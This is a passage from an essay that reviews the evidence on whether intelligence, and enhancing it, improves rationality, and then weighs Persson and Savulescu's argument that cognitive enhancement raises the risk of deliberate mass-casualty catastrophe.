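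West and his colleagues tested whether the sophisticated participants were right to think themselves less biased than average. They measured participants' actual biases and found that how well people avoided a bias was generally unrelated to how immune to it they believed they were. In this sample, then, the sophisticated participants' higher opinion of themselves was mostly unjustified.

A New Yorker article called "Why smart people are stupid" popularized this result but exaggerated it, presenting it as evidence that intelligent people are more prone to bias in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on Less Wrong, points out that West and his colleagues wrote twice in the same paper that most biases weaken as ability rises, and that they presented the blind spot as an exception.

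It is an awkward exception, since people who believe that they are unbiased have little reason to invite criticism or to take it seriously.

### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to seek and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Stanovich and West told one group of people that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 percent thought that the United States should ban it. They told another group the same thing about the Ford Explorer, the American car that the statistic actually described, and only 51 percent thought that Germany should ban it. Participants in the upper half for cognitive ability were as biased as those in the lower half.

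Stanovich and West found the same pattern in opinions that suited people's own habits and loyalties. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. On 15 issues where opinions were biased in this way, the bias was never smaller in the more able group.

More surprisingly, people with an open-minded attitude did not show less myside bias either. Stanovich's group measures "actively open-minded thinking" with a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether people should consider evidence against their opinions. High scorers do better on nearly every other test of bias. Stanovich and Toplak call the questionnaire's failure to predict myside bias "disconcerting", since avoiding that bias is close to the definition of open-mindedness. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) even found slightly more myside bias in people who scored higher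 for open-minded thinking, though the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for party affiliation. People who scored higher for intellectual humility did show slightly less bias after the same adjustment, with a correlation of −0.17.

Stanovich and Toplak suggest that myside bias depends on the strength of the belief. People told that roses on another planet are always brown would readily accept it. They would argue if told that left-handed people there are morally inferior, because equal worth is one of their convictions. Setting aside a conviction may be far harder than setting aside a tempting answer to a puzzle. People who are strongly biased on one subject also tend not to be especially biased on others, while some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. There may therefore be no general tendency toward myside bias for IQ to correlate with.

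Some of what psychologists have called myside bias may be reasonable, since a physicist who hears about a perpetual-motion machine is right to look for the trick. The measurements are also rough. Berthet and de Gardelle searched for tests that give each person a score for a bias, and the only ones they found for myside bias used a single question. Researchers can't check the internal consistency of a one-question test, and a noisy test could hide a small benefit from intelligence.

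A bolder theory holds that intelligence makes myside bias worse, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. The surgeon who kept explaining away a friend's bad accounts would be an example. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested this theory on a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants worked out what a small table of figures showed about a contentious issue, and the researchers repeated the test for five issues. People were more accurate when the answer suited their politics. But those who were good with numbers were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured, and they did not show the greater bias that the theory predicts.

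*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports a similar but less clear result. People who were better with numbers were better at telling apart two fictitious studies on climate change, but the data were not enough to show whether they were less biased towards their own side. The surgeon is still believable, but the evidence does not support the idea that intelligence usually backfires like this. Overall, greater intelligence seems to have little effect on myside bias.

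### A test of rationality as a whole

Studies of single biases can't show how rational a person is overall. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak therefore built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), published in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Visser (2016), in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*, describes it as a prototype. The test takes up to three hours, and its 20 subtests cover areas including probability, scientific reasoning, avoiding tempting wrong answers, financial knowledge, superstition and belief in conspiracy theories.

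According to Scattered Thoughts, Stanovich and his colleagues gave the full rationality test to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and to 397 workers recruited online, who also took a short test of mainly verbal ability. They gave a shorter version of the rationality test to 372 university students. Scores correlated with cognitive ability at 0.69 for the full version and 0.50 for the shorter one. According to the table above, at a correlation of 0.69, below-average rationality is rare among people with an IQ of 130.

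This is hard to reconcile with the tone of Stanovich's earlier work. In their 2014 article, he and West reported correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, and concluded that intelligence does not protect against many kinds of irrational thought. But Burgoyne and colleagues note that in 1998 he and West had already found a correlation of 0.53 between SAT scores and a combined score on several rationality tasks.

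The low and high figures are compatible, because a total score across many tasks is a better measure than the score on any one task. Each score partly reflects luck and the peculiarities of the task, and these largely cancel out when a researcher adds up many tasks. Suppose that 20 subtests each correlate at 0.35 with intelligence and at 0.24 with one another, the average correlation between the rationality tasks in Burgoyne and colleagues' study. Their total would then correlate at about 0.66 with intelligence. The low figures are the better guide to whether a clever person will avoid one particular mistake, and the high figures are the better guide to whether clever people are more rational in general.

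The psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, thought the result undermined the book. If IQ-type tests correlate at 0.695 with the new test, they measure much of what Stanovich had accused them of missing, and Ritchie expected a fuller IQ test to correlate even more strongly. He allowed that there was still room for smart people to do stupid things. (Ritchie also writes that the tests share over two thirds of their variance, but the correct figure is 48 percent, the square of 0.695.)

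His more damaging complaint was that nobody had shown that the CART predicts anything important that IQ does not. Stanovich and his colleagues had written in their preface that this question did not concern them, but it should matter to anyone looking for a separate trait to enhance. If a rationality score predicts nothing about a person's life beyond what IQ already predicts, the two scores may measure much the same thing.

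Other researchers have studied this question with a similar but shorter set of tests and found conflicting results. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in 2007 that people who did badly on tests of decision-making reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even after allowing for intelligence. Berthet and de Gardelle contrast this with a 2022 study by Nikola Erceg and colleagues, in which performance on bias tasks did not predict such outcomes or job satisfaction. Conscientiousness and emotional stability predicted bad outcomes better.

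### Stanovich's replies

Stanovich and his colleagues have several answers to the charge that the CART is really an IQ test. One is that they would be happy if it were, because people might accept an intelligence test made of practical problems more readily than one made of obscure vocabulary. With this answer, they give up the claim that rationality is a separate trait.

They also compare rationality with reading. Reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, yet psychologists still find the word "dyslexia" useful for describing intelligent people who read badly. The comparison shows that a distinction can be useful despite a high correlation, but also that the interesting cases are exceptions to a strong rule.

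Their best evidence comes from the open-mindedness questionnaire. Stanovich and Toplak report that its scores correlated with all 20 subtests of the CART and improved the prediction beyond cognitive ability for 17 of them. Under the model, we would expect this if thinking dispositions matter separately from capacity. How much they contribute is less certain. According to Scattered Thoughts, open-mindedness predicted the full CART score better than SAT scores did. But participants reported their own SAT scores, and half of the online workers gave none, so the comparison may overstate the questionnaire's advantage. In an earlier study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, thinking dispositions explained only 3 percent of the variation in rationality after allowing for SAT scores.

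### Is rationality a separate trait?

Burgoyne and colleagues tested whether intelligence and rationality are distinct traits. Most earlier evidence came from university students, whose similar abilities make correlations look smaller than they are in the general population. Burgoyne's team recruited people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the city of Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. Participants took ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four of rationality. The researchers used a statistical method that estimates what a set of tests have in common and removes the errors specific to each.

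The correlation they found, 0.54, is well below 1, and a model that treated intelligence and rationality as a single trait fitted the data clearly worse. The rationality tests also had something in common that intelligence did not explain. Ritchie had predicted that this kind of method would raise the correlation above the CART's 0.695. It did not here, although three tasks cover far less ground than the CART's 20.

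One of the four original tasks gave the opposite of the expected result. Participants had to estimate, for instance, how likely a patient was to have skin cancer after a positive test, and the more intelligent participants were further from the right answer on average. The wording may be to blame, since some questions left out necessary information. Scoring may also have contributed. The right answer to the cancer question was 67 percent, so someone who trusted the test completely and said 99.5 percent would be about 32 points off, while someone who guessed 50 percent would be only 17 points off. The researchers dropped the task, and the remaining ones mostly measured skill with probability. Dropping it was reasonable, but a trait that appears only after researchers exclude a quarter of their tests is not yet well established.

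They also found that working memory was not significantly linked to rationality once they accounted for attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal and resist distraction. That fits Baron's guess that a pill for working memory would change little. Attention control was so closely tied to reasoning ability that the team had to drop one of its attention tests to separate the two.

Poor measurement affects this whole field. On a reliability scale where 1 means no random error, researchers usually want at least 0.70. Burgoyne's four rationality tasks had reliabilities between 0.44 and 0.69, while most of the ability tests were above 0.80. This random error makes intelligence and rationality look less related than they are. For example, one of the rationality tasks correlated at 0.33 with Raven's matrices, but correcting for the unreliability of both tests raises the correlation to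 0.54.

Berthet and de Gardelle's review, which covers 108 studies and 41 biases, gives a somewhat more favorable picture of reliability. Where researchers reported reliability, it was usually above 0.70, though it was often much lower for tests of framing and sunk costs. But only 14 of the 78 studies that could have reported reliability did, and researchers may be less inclined to publish low figures. The review leaves open whether rationality is one trait or several. Some studies have found a single factor behind people's scores, but more have found several, and in one case the single factor disappeared when the researchers added four more bias tasks.

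Stanovich is comfortable with that, because he has never claimed that rationality has a general factor like the one behind IQ. Learning to use probabilities won't make anyone more patient with money. But this complicates talk of enhancing "rationality", which may be a collection of skills that someone would have to improve one by one.

Recent work has mostly strengthened the evidence that rationality is linked to intelligence. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), scores on trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem correlated at 0.62 with scores on a short intelligence test. People who did well on the trick questions also made more rational choices when they had to infer probabilities for money. In Stanovich's model, performance on such questions is a sign of the reflective mind, so this high correlation suggests that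 capacity and disposition are hard to measure separately. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis which found that people with lower cognitive ability are more easily impressed by sentences that sound deep but mean nothing.

### Which version of the claim survives?

Intelligence and rationality correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7 across broad tests, and clever people usually reason better than others. People with an IQ of 130 are nearly always more rational than the average person.

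Intelligence and rationality are still distinct, and someone can have much more of one than the other. This weaker claim is enough to support part of Muehlhauser's argument, because it means that selecting people for IQ alone will produce many who are brilliant but only moderately rational. It does not show that rationality stops rising at the highest levels of IQ.

The strong claim still looks roughly right for myside bias and the bias blind spot. Intelligence seems to give people little or no protection against favouring their own convictions, or against thinking that only others do this. So there is little evidence that a higher IQ would stop AI researchers from overlooking flaws in a design because they want it to work.

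## Would raising intelligence raise rationality too?

An employer who hires people for their high IQs will usually also get better reasoners, because IQ and rationality correlate at about 0.5 to 0.7. A pill that raised IQ would change people instead of selecting them, and we can't tell from the correlation alone whether their rationality would change too.

IQ and rationality scores could correlate even if neither trait affects the other. If some schools teach vocabulary, pattern puzzles and statistics well, and others teach all three badly, pupils from the good schools will do better on both kinds of test, but a pill that raised IQ would not teach anyone statistics. Families could produce the same correlation if parents who read to their children also teach them to question what they hear. Rationality could also raise IQ scores, since people who like to check their answers probably do better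 on IQ tests.

Genes are another possible link, as research on lifespan illustrates. In *The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic*, Arden, Luciano and colleagues (2015) compared identical and fraternal twins. According to the magazine The Psychologist, they studied 1,312 pairs and found a correlation of 0.12 between IQ and lifespan, 95 percent of which they attributed to genetic differences. This result fits two explanations. Some genes may build both healthier bodies and quicker brains, in which case raising IQ by other means would not lengthen anyone's life. Or genes may raise IQ, and a higher IQ may then help people look after themselves.

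### What the correlation predicts

The simplest assumption is that IQ causes the whole correlation between IQ and rationality, and that the relation is linear. Raising IQ by *k* standard deviations would then raise rationality by an average of *r* × *k* standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation. The pill adds 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations. The table shows the average gain in rationality, in standard deviations, if IQ causes all, half or none of the correlation.

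| Share of the correlation that IQ causes | Gain if *r* = 0.5 | Gain if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.4 |

If the correlation between IQ and rationality exists entirely because higher IQ makes people more rational, people who reach an IQ of 145 by taking an intelligence-enhancing pill will be as rational, on average, as people who have that IQ today. Otherwise they will be less rational, and we will overestimate their rationality if we judge them by our experience with naturally clever people.

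Even in the best case, people with very high IQs are, on average, less exceptional in rationality. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean. If IQ and rationality have a correlation of 0.5, people with that IQ average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean in rationality. Their rationality has a standard deviation of 0.87 (the square root of 1 − *r*²), and about one in 95 of them is as exceptional in rationality as in IQ. If the correlation is 0.7, the average is 2.8, the standard deviation is 0.71, and about one in 22 is equally exceptional in both.

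For the same reason, the cleverest people are usually not the most rational. People at the very top in IQ have nearly everything that raises IQ, including factors that have no effect on rationality. Among a million people, the highest IQ will be about 173. The most rational person in the same million will have an IQ of about 136 on average if the correlation between IQ and rationality is 0.5, and about 151 if it is 0.7. A project that recruited only the people with the highest IQs would probably miss that person.

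The straight-line relationship between IQ and rationality is also an assumption, and it is the one Muehlhauser doubted. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and entirely causal, but rationality stops rising at an IQ of 140. If the pill raised someone's IQ from 130 to 160, their rationality would then rise by a third of a standard deviation instead of a whole one.

### Genes and forecasts

Nobody has raised a group's IQ by 30 points and then tested its rationality. The economist Chris Dawson looked for a natural substitute for such an experiment in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025). He used data on 3,946 people over 50 in England who were interviewed up to nine times between 2002 and 2019. They estimated, as a percentage, their chance of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared their estimates with official life tables, allowing for health, smoking, drinking and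 how long their parents had lived. The average error was 18 percentage points.

People who did better on a set of memory, word and number tasks made smaller errors, and their answers varied less from one interview to the next. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that people in the bottom 2.5 percent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as those made by people in the top 2.5 percent.

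To test whether IQ was the cause, Dawson treated participants' genes as a natural experiment. *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education* did the same for health and income. Each of Dawson's participants had a polygenic score, which predicts IQ by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. People with higher scores made smaller errors, which suggests that intelligence itself improves forecasting.

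Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, reports that each standard deviation increase in IQ reduces the error by nearly 20 percent, which would cut the average error from 18 points to about 15. The 20 percent figure matches the estimate from genes, whereas comparing people's test scores directly gives only about 10 percent. The tests may understate the effect because they measure IQ imperfectly. Alternatively, the larger figure may be too high because the genes also improve forecasts in ways unrelated to IQ.

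The geneticist Christiaan de Leeuw warns that the method often gives strongly biased results when its assumptions fail, as they would in that case. Genes for long life are an obvious possible source of bias, though they are unlikely to explain Dawson's whole result. Dawson's participants were too pessimistic on average, so someone who rightly expected a long life because of good genes would give an answer closer to the life tables without being a better judge of probability. But the same genes would make over-optimistic people look even more wrong, and Dawson found that IQ reduced errors in both directions.

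Family background is harder to rule out, because parents with genes for high IQ may also raise their children differently. Genetic differences between siblings arise by chance, but Dawson compared people from different families and could adjust only for the parents' schooling and occupation.

Part of the effect may also arise because many people answer 0, 50 or 100 percent when they have no precise number in mind. When Dawson allowed for this, the genetic estimate fell to about 14 percent per standard deviation.

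The result still weakens Baron's thought experiment, in which people wake up with better memories and misjudge risks as badly as before. If Dawson is right, cleverer people judge at least one important risk more accurately. However, genes act from birth, so people with favourable ones had decades to learn from experience before they were interviewed. The finding is therefore better evidence about genetic selection than about a pill taken at 40. Dawson told Dolan that there was no reason to expect a different result for younger people or other forecasts, but also no evidence that it would be the same.

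Studies of other forecasts provide some evidence, though without the genetic test. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* (D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) used the cognitive tests that Finnish men take when they enter military service, usually at about 19. Men with higher scores made smaller errors in predicting inflation, and differences in education and income did not explain the pattern. Forecasts in the lowest of nine score groups had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 3.3 in the highest. *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), a study of 36,312 people in Britain, found that those with lower cognitive ability were more likely to be too optimistic about their own finances.

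Together these studies make it likely that a higher IQ would improve people's everyday judgements of probability. They don't address myside bias, since few people are committed to a particular view when they predict the inflation rate.

### The Flynn effect

The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century was something like a slow version of the pill. At 2.5 points per decade, a country gained 20 points in 80 years. If a 0.5 correlation between IQ and rationality comes entirely from IQ's effect on rationality, average rationality should have risen by two thirds of a standard deviation over that time, and about three quarters of people would now be more rational than the average person was at the start.

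We can't check this directly, because nobody gave rationality tests to representative samples of people in 1920. The indirect evidence conflicts. The declines in violence and poverty that Stanovich mentions fit the prediction, but they have many other possible causes. Some repeated American surveys in the 1990s found that belief in pseudoscience was increasing.

James Flynn, after whom the effect is named, attributed the rise in IQ scores to schools and modern jobs, which had taught people to classify things abstractly and to take hypothetical questions seriously. He did not think that people had simply become more intelligent. By today's standards, the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70 or less, yet people then ran farms, shops and households competently.

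Around 1930, the psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in rural Central Asia. He would tell a villager that all bears are white where there is always snow, name a place where there is always snow, and ask what colour the bears were there. One man replied that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. The man wasn't stupid, but he refused to reason from a premise he couldn't vouch for, and IQ tests require that kind of reasoning.

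If Flynn was right, people in the twentieth century learned a new habit of thought, similar to what Stanovich calls decoupling, and the habit raised their IQ scores. This would suggest that education can improve reasoning and test scores together, but it would be poor evidence about what happens when someone raises IQ by other means, such as the pill.

### Above an IQ of 140

Most of this evidence comes from people well below the level that worried Muehlhauser. If IQs followed the bell curve, Dawson's 3,946 participants would include about 15 people above 140, and the 331 people whom Burgoyne and colleagues tested would include about one. The top group of Finnish men starts at an IQ of about 126. In all three studies, a trend that levelled off at 140 would look the same as one that continued.

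The best-known research on exceptional ability is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed thousands of Americans who did extremely well on university entrance tests by the age of 13. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues found that even within the top 1 percent, the highest scorers were more likely than the rest to have earned doctorates, published research and obtained patents decades later.

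This is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence stops being useful above some threshold. But doctorates and patents measure achievement, and a person can earn both while reasoning badly about whether an invention is a good idea. The finding complicates Muehlhauser's argument because it shows that technical output keeps rising with intelligence at levels where nobody has shown that rationality does.

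House and Muehlhauser suggested two surveys as models for testing whether wisdom rises with intelligence. In one, published in 1989, G. Chatillon asked members of Mensa in Canada about the paranormal. According to figures Stanovich cited, 44 percent believed in astrology, 51 percent in biorhythms (fixed cycles that supposedly govern a person's good and bad days) and 56 percent in visitors from outer space.

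These numbers are weak evidence, though they are striking for a club that admits only the top 2 percent. Mensa's threshold is an IQ of about 131, so roughly four in five people who qualify are below 140. Most people who qualify never join, and those who do may be unusual in other ways. *Believe It or Not* (Arthur, 1990), an article in Mensa Canada's magazine, mentions rumours that members are more talkative, stubborn, independent and left-handed than other people, and less religious.

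The survey also needs a comparison with the general public on the same questions, because answers depend heavily on what people are asked. In Gallup polling, 42 percent of American women believed that houses can be haunted, but only 21 percent of Americans believed in witches.

Larger studies suggest that intelligence reduces such beliefs somewhat. *Intelligence and Individual Differences in Astrological Belief* (Edwards, March and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 8,553 Americans and found that more intelligent people believed less in astrology. However, in a 2016 study by Stephen Gray and David Gallo, described in *The Psychologist*, belief in psychic powers was associated with weak analytical thinking but not with lower general intelligence, as Stanovich's model would predict.

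The other survey House and Muehlhauser suggested is about belief in God. In 1998 Edward Larson and Larry Witham sent a questionnaire to 517 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, and slightly more than half replied. *Scientists reject God* (Chadwick, 1998) reports that 65.2 percent of the biologists and 79.0 percent of the physical scientists did not believe in God, and that most of the others were agnostic. Seven percent were believers, according to Discover Magazine's *Ecklund vs Larson & Witham on Religion Among Elite Scientists*. Surveys of the period found that about 40 percent of scientists in general and 93 percent of all Americans were believers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sciences and Faith*.

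Larson and Witham didn't measure anyone's IQ, so the apparent steady decline in belief with rising ability may have other causes. Existing members of the academy elect new ones, for example, and may prefer people like themselves. Belief among leading scientists was about 28 percent in 1914, so it depends on the period as well as the person.

The wording matters too. Larson and Witham reused questions from that early survey, which asked about a God "in intellectual and affective communication with humankind". *Do Scientists Really Reject God*, published by the NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, calls these questions badly designed. It points out that when Larson and Witham asked about evolution instead, 40 percent of prominent scientists said God had guided it.

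### Who decides what counts as philosophical success?

Belief in astrology is a better test of philosophical success than belief in God, because researchers have checked astrology's predictions and found them worthless. But rejecting astrology takes little philosophical skill. Experts still disagree on the questions that demand the most skill, so nobody can check the answers.

A study of political beliefs shows how much the marking scheme matters. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, used IQ scores for members of more than 300 families, taken when the children were about 15, and asked the children about their politics in their early thirties. Some of the children were adopted. This let the researchers compare people who grew up in the same home or whose parents' genes were known,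 which Dawson could not do.

Within families, more intelligent members tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, even after the researchers controlled for education and income. Genetic scores for intelligence gave the same result. Edwards and his colleagues think this may be the strongest evidence so far that intelligence directly changes political beliefs.

A researcher who counts liberal views as correct could conclude from this data that raising IQ would raise philosophical success, and a conservative could conclude the opposite. The study supports the more modest claim that making people cleverer would probably change their values and opinions somewhat. It also counts against using religion as the test of philosophical success. IQ and the genetic scores both predicted how religious people were, but the within-family effects that Edwards and his colleagues emphasise are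 on social liberalism and authoritarianism. The link between intelligence and atheism may therefore owe more to family background.

A better test would take problems that were philosophically confusing until someone solved them, and give them to volunteers who don't yet know the solutions. Researchers could then mark the answers without relying on their own opinions.

### Trade-offs

An argument from evolution suggests that raising IQ could do harm, rather than merely fail to improve rationality. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why evolution hasn't already made the small chemical changes in the brain that can improve memory or attention, if those changes have no drawbacks. They answered that there usually are drawbacks.

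Longer concentration can hurt performance within a single task. Someone looking for ideas has to decide when to give up on one approach and try another. In Hills and Hertwig's simple model, each approach yields results quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and switching takes five seconds. With their numbers, it is best to switch after about three seconds. Staying for ten seconds lowers the average yield per second by more than a third. A drug that lengthens concentration will therefore help people who give up too early and hurt those who already persist long enough.

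They cite experiments that fit this. In one, modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, an amphetamine helped weaker performers on a test of creative word association but made stronger performers do worse.

The other kind of drawback is that improving one ability can weaken another. Luria also studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. He had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression and could not pick out the features that stayed the same. Hills and Hertwig argue that if evolution has already found the best balance between two abilities, improving one will weaken the other enough to outweigh the gain.

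If IQ and rationality were two such abilities, the pill could make people less rational. None of Hills and Hertwig's evidence shows that they are. The positive correlation between the traits seems to count against a trade-off, but not decisively. Rich people tend to have bigger houses and more expensive cars than poor people, yet anyone on a fixed budget who spends more on a house has less for a car. Similarly, healthy and well-educated people could do better on both traits even if raising IQ alone lowered rationality.

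The evolutionary argument is weaker where conditions have changed. Evolution favoured traits that helped people have surviving children when food was scarce and childbirth was dangerous. A brain that was larger or used more energy was a greater burden then, but many people today could easily get the extra calories. There was also no selection pressure to balance memory against the ability to judge a technology that nobody had invented. Hills and Hertwig accept that the mind is not optimal and that people can improve it.

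Their examples are also mostly stimulants and rare individuals, whereas genetic selection would work with variants that many healthy people already carry. People with high IQs are not, on the whole, less healthy or less rational than others. This is reassuring about moderate gains, but it is much weaker evidence about an IQ of 205.

Hills and Hertwig advise researchers to look widely for side effects and to report results separately for people who start with different levels of ability. For amplification, this would mean recruiting volunteers who are already very able and testing their rationality as well as their IQ before and after.

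## Could cleverer people make deliberate catastrophe more likely?

Even if a higher IQ makes people more rational, it may not make them kinder, and a rational person who wants to kill millions is more dangerous than an irrational one. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this is a reason against cognitive enhancement unless humanity's moral character improves as well. They worried that small terrorist groups and disturbed individuals could get biological or nuclear weapons.

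### The argument

Their argument has four premises.

1. As scientific knowledge grows, small groups and even single individuals become able to harm millions of people.
2. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
3. Among billions of people, at least a few will want to cause harm on that scale.
4. Cognitive enhancement speeds up the growth of knowledge.

Conclusion: cognitive enhancement makes the misuse of weapons of mass destruction more likely, until someone finds an effective way to improve people's morals.

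In their summary, which the philosopher John Harris quotes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), they say only that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse". They add that moral enhancement on the scale required is not yet possible and probably won't be soon. By moral enhancement they mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, through education as well as drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods. They thought everyone should have to use such methods if safe and effective ones ever appeared.

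The premise about harm is the least obvious. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) gives two reasons for it. First, most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many, because you can only save people who are in danger. Second, a person needs many conditions to stay alive, and an attacker has to remove only one of them, while a protector has to maintain them all.

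Persson and Savulescu call the worst case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Even an attack that killed millions would fall far short of that.

### The arithmetic of many actors

In the mid-twentieth century, only a few governments could have destroyed civilisation. Persson and Savulescu expect that "perhaps millions" of people will gain that power this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

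Suppose that *N* people are capable of causing a catastrophe, that each independently has a probability *p* of attempting it in a given year, and that every attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which rises with *N*. The table uses a *p* of one in a million, equivalent to an average of one attempt per person every million years.

| Capable people | Risk per year | Risk per century | Even chance of a catastrophe within |
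|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 6,900 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 10% | over 99.9% | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 8 months |

The imaginary pill that adds 30 IQ points could greatly increase the yearly risk shown in this table. Suppose that 10,000 people are capable today, all with IQs of at least 145, and that their number grows in proportion to the number of people above that score. The pill would make such scores nearly 120 times as common, so about 1.2 million people would be capable, and the yearly risk would rise from 1 percent to about 69 percent.

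The physician John Sotos published a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). It has one parameter for the spread of biotechnology, estimated from the medical research database PubMed, and another for human psychology and society. Even with optimistic assumptions about psychology, the model gives human civilisation a median survival time of decades to centuries. Only one civilisation in 10^24 would survive for 80 times the median. This figure comes from halving the number of survivors 80 times, so it assumes that the risk stays the same however much people learn about defending themselves.

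These results are only as good as their assumptions, and several of those are doubtful.

The formula treats people as acting independently, but real attackers recruit and imitate one another, and argue among themselves. If attempts came only from groups of ten, a million capable people would produce a yearly risk of about 10 percent instead of 63 percent.

It also treats *p* as known, although nobody has measured it. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be either zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but the risk per century from 10,000 capable people falls from 63 percent to 43 percent, because there is no danger in half of the cases.

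Another assumption is that capable people are as willing as everyone else to cause a catastrophe. According to a bioterrorism assessment framework from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a group's intention to attack is linked mainly to its ideology and its capability mainly to how it is organised, but the two are not independent in practice. Scientists with long training and good careers may be much less willing than average, while a secretive cult might be both capable and willing.

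The most important assumption is that every attempt succeeds. If incompetence and good defences stop 99 attempts out of 100, a million capable people create a yearly risk of only 1 percent, the same as 10,000 would if every attempt succeeded.

Greater intelligence might change people's willingness to cause a catastrophe as well as the number who are capable of it. Edwards and his colleagues found that the more intelligent members of a family tend to be less authoritarian, which is mildly encouraging. But willingness would have to fall to less than a hundredth of its present level to cancel the increase in capable people in the example above, and nothing in their research suggests so large an effect. Terrorists are often well educated already, according to an article in the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism.

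### Fenton's dilemma

The philosopher Elizabeth Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, pointed out that biological moral enhancement would require a great deal of new science, and Persson and Savulescu agree. If cleverer scientists would do that science faster, slowing cognitive enhancement would delay both the added risk of deliberate catastrophe and the moral enhancement meant to reduce it.

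Fenton also accused them of conflating scientific progress with cognitive enhancement, which is only one means to it. In Fenton's reading, this led them to the surprising conclusion that all scientific progress is bad for humanity on balance. The distinction matters in practice because a government that fears engineered viruses can restrict research on them without making anyone less intelligent. An enhanced population might also include better economists and politicians as well as better virologists.

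The disagreement is partly about how to weigh small chances of disaster. Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to play. Fenton replied that the gains are small only for people who already live well. Someone facing disease or crop failure has much more to win. Refusing to play is also dangerous, since enhanced scientists might solve a problem such as climate change that could otherwise threaten human survival.

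Persson and Savulescu replied by defending the special weight they give to even slight risks of a major catastrophe. This answers the objection about quality of life, because no improvement in comfort compensates for extinction, but it doesn't address the danger of refusing enhancement. If enhancing and refusing both carry a small risk of extinction, the special weight applies to both, and someone still has to estimate which risk is larger.

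Their reply to Harris is more conciliatory. Harris had accused them of wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was ready. They denied it, asked why people couldn't have both, and proposed directing some of the faster science towards moral enhancement. In a later paper they went further than in 2008, suggesting that technological progress has been bad overall since about the 1950s, for as long as people can't handle its products responsibly. But they still did not call for a halt, so many supporters of the pill could accept their practical recommendation.

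*Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (Gordon and Ragonese, 2022) proposes giving cognitive enhancement first only to researchers who are looking for safe ways to improve people morally. Once they succeed, the public could have cognitive enhancement too, but only if they also accept moral enhancement. This would keep *N* small during the dangerous period only if nobody else obtained the early methods. A pill would be easier to smuggle than most weapons, and Muehlhauser thought that kind of exclusivity would be very difficult to maintain.

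### Harris and the defenders

Harris disputed the premise that harming is easier than helping. He cited newspaper reports from 26 December 2009 that Jasper Schuringa, a Dutch film director, had jumped on a passenger who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. Schuringa probably saved about 290 people, nine times as many as a gunman had killed in a few minutes at Virginia Tech in 2007. Harris also cited vaccination, which takes seconds per person and has saved millions of lives.

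These examples show that people can save lives quickly, but they don't refute Persson and Savulescu's claim that people have fewer opportunities to save lives than to kill. Schuringa had his opportunity only because a bomber was on the same plane. Persson and Savulescu also noted that the final campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while spreading an infection takes less knowledge than preventing one.

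Harris's best point is that cognitive enhancement would also help the people who develop vaccines, and Harris calls it our best prospect of self-defence. The pill makes everyone cleverer, so if only one person in a million is planning an attack, nearly all the extra brainpower goes to people who aren't. A single good vaccine or detection system can also work against every attacker who uses the same kind of weapon, so defenders don't have to match attackers one for one.

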